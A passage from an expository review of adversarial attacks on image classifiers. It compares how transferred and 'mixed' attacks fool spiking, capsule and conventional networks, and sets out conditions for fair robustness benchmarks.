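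SEW-ResNet is the hardest to fool with transferred attacks. No other model's adversarial examples fooled it on more than 15.3% of images, but a direct attack fooled it on 92.0%. Xu and colleagues didn't test examples from a separately trained SEW-ResNet, which an attacker who knew the architecture would try.

### One image that fools several networks

Low transfer could mean that two networks have no adversarial examples in common, in which case a defender could run both and compare their answers. Xu and colleagues tested this possibility with their mixed attack, which searches for a single image that fools every network in a group.

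1. For each spiking network, try several surrogates and keep the gradient that raises the loss most.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient for each conventional network or transformer.
3. Add up the gradients, with a separate weight for each network and each pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction of the sum's sign, within the budget.
5. Adjust the weights to favour changes that bring the networks closer to a wrong answer.

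An attack counts as successful only if both networks in a pair misclassify the image. The table compares the mixed attack with the best attack computed on one network alone and with SAGA, an earlier method that gives the two networks fixed, equal weights.

| Pair on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Best single-network attack | SAGA | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L and SEW-ResNet | 12.5% | 23.9% | 96.8% |
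| Conventional VGG-16 and SEW-ResNet | 18.5% | 26.6% | 90.4% |
| SEW-ResNet and converted VGG-16 | 15.3% | 18.4% | 73.4% |
| Conventional and converted VGG-16 | 90.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

A transformer and a spiking network therefore share adversarial examples for almost every image, within the usual limit on perturbation size. Attacks on a single network rarely find them because they aren't designed to fool both networks. The automatic weights are not essential. Another attack, which combines both gradients with manually chosen weights, momentum and random changes to the input, succeeded on 86.6% of images against the conventional VGG-16 and a spiking ResNet-18, compared with 90.4% for the mixed attack.

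Combining adversarially trained spiking networks looks more promising, but counting only the images on which both networks are fooled exaggerates the benefit. Auto-PGD fooled one such network on 56.0% of images and another on 100%, but fooled both at once on only 8.1%. The mixed attack raised this to 25.4%. At least one network classifies each remaining image correctly, but the defender doesn't know which, so disagreement between the two can flag a possible attack but can't reliably identify the correct class.

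None of these experiments included a capsule network, and there seem to be no published results on transfer between capsule and spiking networks. The mixed attack could include a capsule network by using the gradient of that network's averaged votes.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair test of the three architectures would start with networks of similar clean accuracy, as Michels and colleagues did. Where this isn't possible, the evaluator can use only images that all the networks classify correctly, as Xu and colleagues did. This removes the difference in clean accuracy but excludes the images that the weakest network misclassifies. The networks should also have the same training data and augmentation, and adversarial training should be used for all of them or none.

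Similar size is harder to define. A spiking network can have exactly as many weights as a conventional one and use far less energy, because spikes replace multiplications with additions. Xu and colleagues estimate that a multiplication with an addition uses 4.6 picojoules, and an addition alone 0.9. By this estimate, a conventional version of SEW-ResNet would use 12.6 times as much energy as the spiking version on CIFAR-10, but a conventional VGG-16 would use only 1.8 times as much as its converted spiking version on ImageNet. With the same energy limit, a spiking network could therefore be considerably larger than a conventional one. In capsule networks, routing adds computation without adding weights, so the number of weights can also be misleading. A study should report both weights and computation, and which of them it matched.

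For a fair comparison, the attacker must have the same perturbation budget, on the same pixel scale, against every network. The simplest way to do this is to apply the perturbation to the original image, before any resizing, standardising or conversion to spikes. Event recordings need a separate comparison, with networks of all three kinds trained on the same recordings and the same time bins.

The attacks themselves can't be identical, because an attack that suits one architecture may fail on another for reasons unrelated to robustness, as the vote attack and the adaptive surrogates of Wang and colleagues showed. A suitable set of attacks might be:

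- for conventional networks, AutoAttack;
- for capsule networks, PGD on the outputs and on the votes, plus a version that keeps routing in the forward pass and replaces it only in the gradient;
- for spiking networks, PGD with several surrogates, including one that adapts to each neuron, averaged over many runs if the encoding is random;
- for all three, Square Attack and examples transferred from the other networks in the test.

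The evaluator should combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does. The transferred examples also check the white-box attacks. If they fool a network more often than examples made from its own gradients, as happened with the converted VGG-16, the evaluator should strengthen the white-box attack before ranking the networks.

Each architecture also needs several training runs. Many of the reported differences between architectures are only a few percentage points, and comparing one network of each type can't show whether such a gap comes from the design or from chance in training.
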